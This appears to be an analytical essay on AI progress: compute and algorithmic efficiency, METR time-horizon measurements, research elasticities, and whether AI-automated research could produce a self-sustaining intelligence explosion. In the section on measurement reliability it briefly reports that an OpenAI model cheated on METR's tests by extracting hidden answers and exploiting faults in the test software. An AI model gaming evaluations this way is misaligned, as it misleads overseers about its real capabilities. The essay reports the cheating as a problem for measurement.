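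Compute doesn't seem to have grown nearly fast enough to explain a time horizon that doubles every four months. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If a dollar bought 1.4 times as much compute as the year before, research compute grew 2.5-fold. OpenAI's compute and time horizon had previously grown at nearly the same rate, so the proportional rule would predict a doubling about every nine months. A doubling every four months would have required compute to grow eightfold. The spending figures are uncertain, but the error is probably too small to explain the difference.

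GPT-5 shows how a developer can make progress with less training compute. Developers pre-train a language model on a huge amount of text, then improve it through post-training. Until 2024, most models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods then taught models to reason through problems step by step, often by using reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. According to Epoch AI, these methods let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer that used to spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training.

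Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model for GPT-5 because it was under pressure from competitors and the new methods weren't ready to use at GPT-4.5's scale. GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but its total development probably used more. This contradicts the assumption that training compute and experimental compute grow together, but it is compatible with the idea that experiments drive algorithmic progress.

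The gains may have been a one-off, in which case they would be weaker evidence that AI progress depends less on compute than Whitfill and colleagues suppose. Suppose post-training starts at 1 per cent of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, a pace that Epoch AI cites. After eight months it uses as much compute as pre-training, while total compute has only doubled. After that, tripling post-training doubles the total. Epoch AI therefore expected in September 2025 that such growth couldn't last much more than a year, and that OpenAI's next flagship model would again need more training compute.

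METR's November figures show no slowdown yet, which counts against the view that post-training that uses little compute explains everything. Another likely cause is AI's help with research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check this.

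Neither finding shows what would happen if compute grew more slowly. Progress can speed up for other reasons and still depend on compute for much of its growth. Suppose the seven-month trend was entirely due to compute, and something else has since shortened the doubling time to four months. Halving compute growth would then halve compute's contribution and lengthen the doubling time to 5.6 months, slowing progress by 29 per cent. The slowdown would be larger if the new cause also needs compute, which is likely, since reinforcement learning and AI research assistants run on the same chips.

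### How reliable are the measurements?

Some of the apparent acceleration could come from the time-horizon scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, so its successors started near the bottom of this easier range. The later rise from half an hour to a working week was beyond that range and needs another explanation.

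The longest tasks are the hardest to calibrate. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29 per cent of the tasks have no usable data on how long humans take, so METR relies on an expert's estimate. METR says most of its longer tasks rely on such estimates, and that a systematic error in them could distort the acceleration it measured in 2025. It also warned that its previous set of tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The new set has longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

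Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes extracted hidden answers or exploited faults in the test software. METR (2026) found that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and scored these attempts.

A horizon of a month or more is also hard to interpret. METR's older tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves collaboration. METR says it can't tell from its tasks whether a system with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with regular feedback from a manager. Time horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. In the November update, METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations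 useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Data from inside companies show slower progress on some measures. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the task length OpenAI's systems can handle in real research at 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports these success rates for agents working alone:

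| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a logistic curve like METR's to the two points for each month gives a 50 per cent horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough because they use only two points per month, especially at 80 per cent, which is far outside the observed range. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved. But the calculation shows how Naam's criticism can be right even if the 50 per cent horizon is growing fast. It also makes forecasts at 80 per cent reliability, including the seven-year delay, less trustworthy, because they assume the 80 per cent horizon will keep growing as it did in the past.

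### How strongly does research depend on compute?

Other models include research inputs besides compute, so they give compute less influence over the pace of research. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates from interviews and surveys that ten times as much experimental compute gives about 2.5 times as much research effort, an elasticity of 0.40. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models international agreements to pause AI, uses an elasticity of 0.5, which is an assumption rather than an estimate from data. At that value, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress.

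OpenAI's survey of its own researchers provides a rough check on the weight of 0.33 for compute. The median researcher would give up 30 per cent of the team's compute to keep their best coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. If those two losses are equally harmful, and the weights of compute and labour add up to one, compute has a weight of 0.59. The answers are opinions about small teams over a short period, but they suggest that compute may matter more than the lower weight implies.

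| Source | Elasticity of research to compute | Effect of 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues, version with labour | 0.33 | 2.1 times |
| AI Futures Project | 0.40 | 2.5 times |
| Gan | 0.50 | 3.2 times |
| Implied by OpenAI's survey | 0.59 | 3.9 times |

The four figures are not exactly comparable, because Gan's measures the pace of overall capability progress and the others measure research effort. All are well below 1, so a company with a tenth of the compute would do research at a quarter to half the pace.

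These elasticities compare different amounts of compute at one moment. When growth in compute slows, the gap between actual compute and the level it would have reached widens gradually. If compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, it is at half that level after one year and at an eighth after three. At an elasticity of 0.40, after one year research runs at 76 per cent of the pace it would otherwise have had, and after three years at 44 per cent.

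The timing of a slowdown in compute growth can matter as much as the elasticity. In one version of the AI Futures Project's model, AI learns to automate coding in 2030. If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, that date moves to 2039. If compute stops growing at the start of 2029, the date moves only to March 2031, because developers have a much larger stock of chips by then and are close to automating coding.

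### Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ

The size of the slowdown also depends on how fast algorithms improve. Slower growth in compute slows AI progress less if algorithms contribute most of the growth in effective compute and would keep improving without more chips.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, with a confidence interval from about twofold to 37-fold. Their central estimate is close to the threefold rate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They calculate how fast effective compute would have to grow to produce the observed time horizons, then divide by the growth in training compute. Small changes in the elasticity of time horizon with respect to effective compute therefore have a large effect on the result. If time horizons double every seven months and training compute grows fourfold a year, an elasticity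 of 0.5 implies that algorithms improve 2.7-fold a year, and an elasticity of 0.4 implies 4.9-fold.

A remainder also includes every other cause of progress. If the horizon doubles every four months and compute still grows fourfold, the same calculation gives algorithmic progress of 24-fold a year. Some of that would come from moving compute from pre-training to post-training, or from using more compute while a model answers. Estimates that cover only pre-training are lower partly because they leave out such gains. Tests on small models also miss gains that grow with scale, such as those Gundlach and colleagues found.

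The table shows what the time horizon's doubling time, initially seven months, would become if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year. Each column assumes that a different share of the growth in algorithmic efficiency slows along with compute growth.

| Algorithmic efficiency grows, per year | None of it depends on compute | Half of it does | All of it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10.5 months | 12 months | 14 months |
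| 3.5-fold | 9.5 months | 11.3 months | 14 months |
| 10-fold | 8.6 months | 10.7 months | 14 months |
| 37-fold | 8.1 months | 10.3 months | 14 months |

The last column follows the rule of Whitfill and colleagues. If all algorithmic progress depends on compute, halving the growth of compute halves algorithmic progress too, so overall progress halves however fast algorithms have been improving. The two outer columns are probably wrong, because researchers need compute to test their ideas but also gain from more people, better tools and better training data. The middle column is therefore the most plausible, with a doubling time of ten to 12 months. On that view, halving the growth of compute would slow AI progress by about a third to two-fifths.

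## Could AI that automates research outrun its resource limits?

An AI system that does research can improve algorithms, and better algorithms get more work out of the chips a developer already owns. If the improved system then does research even faster, progress could keep speeding up while the supply of chips stays fixed. Orban conjectures that very capable AI might overcome resource damping, but does not say when this would happen. Several economic models give conditions for it, and automating research alone does not meet them.

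### The research feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into two links. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems improve the algorithms further. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up even when compute and the number of human researchers stay constant.

Improvements also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which works against the loop. Let A be algorithmic efficiency. With compute and staff constant, the speed at which A improves depends on A alone:

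dA/dt ∝ A^e.

The exponent e is the elasticity of that speed with respect to A, and it is the sum of two effects:

e = direct effect of A on further improvement + (effect of A on capability × effect of capability on research).

In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect is well below 1. The product in brackets is what AI adds. The relative growth rate of A is proportional to A^(e − 1), so it rises if e is above 1 and falls if e is below 1. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, later ones take this long:

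| Doubling | e = 0.8 | e = 1 | e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 13.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| 5th | 20.9 months | 12 months | 6.9 months |
| 10th | 41.8 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |

If e is 0.8, each doubling would take longer than the last even if AI did all the research. A machine able to design better machines would then not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. If e stayed at 1.2, an infinite number of doublings would fit into less than eight years, so e would have to fall at some point.

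It could fall quite early if AI is good at improving only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to a tenth. The total falls to 55 per cent of what it was. Even if that process needed no compute at all, the total would fall only to 50 per cent, so efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of unevenness to cause temporary growth spurts.

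### How fixed compute caps research

Research on AI takes thought and experiments, and experiments need compute. Let L be research labour, whether human or AI, and K the compute available for experiments, with both equal to 1 at the start. Economists often combine two such inputs in a constant-elasticity production function:

speed of research = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The exponent ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, research needs both inputs. In that case, if K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks toward zero and the speed approaches a cap of 2^(−1/ρ). If ρ is zero or positive, the speed has no cap.

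| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | none |

With ten times the labour, research runs 2.8 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 3.2 times as fast if ρ is 0. A laboratory could hardly measure that difference, yet only in the first case is there a cap on how much extra labour can speed up research. Early gains from AI researchers are therefore weak evidence of how far the gains can go.

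The caps also depend on the assumption of equal weights. The previous section's estimates of compute's weight ranged from 0.33 to 0.59. At a ρ of −0.5, those two weights would give caps of about 9 and 3 instead of 4, so extra researchers help least where experiments are already the main constraint.

A cap on the speed of research limits progress more than it first appears to, because each further percentage gain takes more research. Suppose algorithmic efficiency is growing threefold a year, and the research needed for a given percentage gain rises in proportion to the efficiency already reached. Unlimited AI labour then becomes available overnight, but a fixed supply of compute for experiments caps research at ten times its former speed. Efficiency grows ten times as fast at first, but its growth rate falls back to the old level after ten months, when efficiency has risen tenfold, and keeps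 falling. In those ten months, the laboratory makes about as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old rate. If the cap were 32 times the former speed, it would make just over three years' worth of progress in under 11 months.

With the cap of ten, a rival without AI researchers would catch up with the first laboratory after 3.3 years if its staff and compute kept growing fast enough for its algorithms to keep improving threefold a year. Steady growth in inputs eventually contributes more than even a very large one-off increase in research speed.

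### What laboratories' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily labour can replace compute. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If laboratories responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests the two inputs can replace each other, whereas if the ratio barely changed, laboratories probably need both together.

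Whitfill and Wu use 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage change in the ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by one per cent. It equals 1/(1 − ρ), so a value above 1 means no cap. Their first estimate is 2.58, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6.

The second version counts experiments near the size of the largest models, assuming that small experiments don't show what works at full scale. The largest models have grown so fast that such an experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation has become cheaper. This version's estimate is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

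The second version describes AI research more realistically, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had one figure for research compute, from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every laboratory and every year. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but they have no evidence that it did. Their method also fixes the number of large experiments by assumption, so it can't show how laboratories respond when that number changes. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

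Other figures are rough too, since headcounts include product and operations staff and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The first estimate is also doubtful because adding the size of training runs to the regression changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if that version of the model were right. Neither estimate is reliable enough to establish or rule out a cap.

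### Will compute bind early?

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that scarce compute probably won't stop the acceleration in its early stages. He starts from the sceptics' best evidence, economists' estimates of ρ for labour and capital, which range from −1.2 to −0.15 and imply caps between about 2 and 100. Epoch AI has cited an estimate for US manufacturing that implies a cap of about 6.

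Davidson doubts that these figures apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour many thousands of times. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the typical one. Producers also usually find ways around a scarce input if they have time to reorganise, and fast AI researchers might reorganise in weeks.

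He also argues that research needs compute only to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. The supply of experiments can then grow along with the supply of labour, even without more chips.

Sceptics can reply that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest models. Better algorithms don't let researchers run more of these experiments, because developers use the same gains to build more capable models. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

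The answer is weaker than it looks because laboratories' staff and total compute also grew enormously over the same decade, which may have made up for having fewer large experiments. Part of the algorithmic gain also came from scale, if the results of Gundlach and colleagues hold for large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by either algorithmic quality A or T, whichever is smaller. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000, but further improvements in algorithms don't raise it until the developer has more compute.

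Davidson's top-ranked argument is that developers need only one way to improve AI without compute-heavy experiments. They might learn enough from small experiments, or they might build better software tools around existing models. Scarce compute would stop the acceleration only if it held back every such approach.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. If algorithms normally improve threefold a year, growth on that scale takes more than ten years, so they would have to improve more than ten times as fast on average. With equal weights, that is impossible if ρ is below about −0.3, as the manufacturing estimate is. His forecast therefore depends on AI research being considerably more flexible than a factory, which is plausible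 but which nobody has measured.

Acceleration could still be dramatic before it ends. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

### Tasks that still need people

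Besides experiments, tasks that only people can do could also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides research into these tasks and those that AI can do. In the paper, "effective compute" means the amount of AI labour that the available chips can supply, which rises as models need less computation to run. "Capability" means the share of research tasks that AI can do, which is much narrower than performance in general.

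Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers. With Tadepalli's central assumption about how far tasks depend on one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.61), its research capacity, in human-researcher equivalents, would be:

| AI labour available | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to 4,000 researchers | 3,400 | 5,000 |
| Equal to 40,000 researchers | 5,100 | 35,000 |

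Ten times as much AI labour raises capacity by only about half if people still have to do half the tasks. Automating more tasks without adding AI labour helps about as little, because the same chips are then spread over more tasks. Doing both raises capacity tenfold.

An explosion can sustain itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the capacity that each limit allows. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, while the number of researchers has grown at 0.86. Each doubling of research effort therefore brings about 1.07 doublings of efficiency (0.92/0.86), just above the one doubling required.

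The limit set by tasks that only humans can do looks easier to overcome. Tadepalli uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to calculate that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. If horizon growth that comes from more compute is excluded, a doubling of research effort brings 3.45 doublings of the capacity that human-only tasks allow.

Both estimates are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 per cent of the simulations, which is a firmer result. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from about 9 per cent a year for gains that don't depend on scale to 3.2-fold a year for the cost of running open models. An explosion occurred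 in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

The model leaves out compute for experiments. Adding another essential input in fixed supply could only make an explosion harder to sustain, so in that respect the 49 per cent figure is too high. It may also be too high because METR's tasks are self-contained and AI has made slower progress on messier work. On the other hand, AI could choose research directions better than any person can. The model treats that only as an increase in efficiency, which may understate its effect.

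### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of the loop's present strength. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × research gain per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1.

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. The last term is about 6.5, the number of points a model gains when effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, meaning that a model that scores one point higher has to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

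Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was still doubtful that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. The fourfold figure is probably too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

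The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7 per cent. Anthropic's self-reported gain would then be large enough, but METR's figures still wouldn't be. The average gain per point can also be lower than the recent gain. If the total gain rose from twofold to fourfold during the last five of the 16 points, each of those points added 15 per cent.

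Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, but is getting stronger. That is a reasonable reading, although the numbers are also consistent with a loop already close to the threshold. They report that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that AI labour has become more valuable, but any faster progress that followed would have required a large increase in inputs.

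METR found in October that Anthropic's models have improved faster since late 2025, which also fits a strengthening feedback loop. But compute was growing throughout that period. Self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue even if compute stopped growing, and no laboratory has tested whether it would.

### Land, energy and the wider economy

AI could also raise its resource limits. Cunningham and colleagues add a second loop, in which more capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that rapid technological progress will cause an "industrial explosion", a sustained increase in how fast industry expands.

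In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examine whether physical limits would prevent explosive growth, which they define as growth in the world economy of at least 30 per cent a year, enough to double it every 2.6 years. If AI can do most human work, a larger economy can pay for more AI workers, which enlarge it further. They calculate that growth accelerates if doubling all the machines and AI workers, with land and other fixed resources unchanged, raises output by at least 60 per cent, so it can accelerate even with considerable diminishing returns.

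Buildings and other urban uses take up about 1.5 per cent of the world's habitable land, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries roughly 1,000 times as much energy as people use. If an economy growing by 30 per cent a year never used land or energy more efficiently, it would run out of land after 16 years and of sunlight after 27. Practical limits would come sooner, since people also need land for food and nature. If only a tenth of the habitable land were available for building, the economy would use it up in seven years. Erdil and Besiroglu are right that such limits don't rule out a period of explosive growth, but that period could be short.

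Construction speed is a tighter constraint. The stock of machines, buildings and power stations would also have to grow by around 30 per cent a year. China's economy grew by about 10 per cent a year during its fastest decades and about 15 per cent at its peak. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help close the gap, and that resource limits probably won't prevent explosive growth. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

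Samuel Hammond disagrees in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), though his main objections aren't about land or energy. He argues that the models assume their conclusion, because they let AI workers produce more AI workers without returns falling far enough to stop the process. Erdil and Besiroglu take the return on research from historical data, but Hammond expects it to fall towards zero as AI researchers become abundant. He also doubts that gains in one industry add up across the economy, since a better way to make pizza may not help anyone make hamburgers. Finally, he argues that people have to want what the machines produce, and even the rich have only 24 hours a day to consume it.

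The first objection is the most serious. If the return on research fell from 0.32 to 0.1, doubling the machines and AI workers would have to raise output by at least 87 per cent instead of 60. Any scarce resource could then stop the acceleration much more easily. The consumption argument is weaker over a few years, because spending on factories and data centres counts as output too. Hammond replies that investment without customers ends in waste, citing China's empty cities. He expects AI to speed up growth temporarily, perhaps dramatically, but can't imagine sustained growth of 30 per cent a year.

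Work that still needs people could also limit the gain. In a simple model by Erdil and Besiroglu, output rises 100-fold if AI takes over 90 per cent of tasks and ρ is −1. If AI takes over only 75 per cent and ρ is −2, output rises eightfold, enough for about eight years of growth at 30 per cent a year. Both figures assume unlimited AI labour for the automated tasks. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, so even the eightfold gain would require many more chips or much more efficient software.

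### A delayed, higher or irrelevant ceiling

A delayed ceiling requires the least, because AI only has to speed up research for a while before experiments, human tasks or the limits of software slow it again. Any negative value of ρ eventually produces this outcome unless ideas stop getting harder to find. The delay could be from months to several years of ordinary progress, and current AI tools may already be contributing to it. Even with unlimited experiments, software could reach a limit, like the highly uncertain one in *GATE*.

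To raise the ceiling, AI would have to increase the supply of chips, electricity and money. If the world's stock of AI chips grew threefold a year instead of 2.3-fold, after three years it would be 2.2 times as large as it would have been at the slower rate. Better chip designs and higher revenue would help first, but a new factory takes years to build and needs skilled workers who are already scarce. Faster construction would probably require capable robots as well as better software. Gains from algorithms are therefore likely to come before a higher ceiling, and progress would still depend on how fast the ceiling rose.

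A ceiling would not matter in practice if AI could reach any level of capability that people care about before resources held it back. That requires a high enough return to research, as well as a ρ of zero or more. Whitfill and Wu show that, if AI can fully replace human researchers and ρ is positive, acceleration continues when the return exceeds 1. If ρ is exactly zero and the two inputs have equal weight, the return has to exceed 2, because research speeds up only with the square root of the labour. Cunningham and colleagues put the return at about 1, and the central estimates that Tadepalli collects from studies of software run from 0.83 to 1.89. All these estimates are below 2, so they imply that labour would have to replace experiments more easily than it does at a ρ of zero. Davidson, however, considers returns comfortably high enough even at zero.
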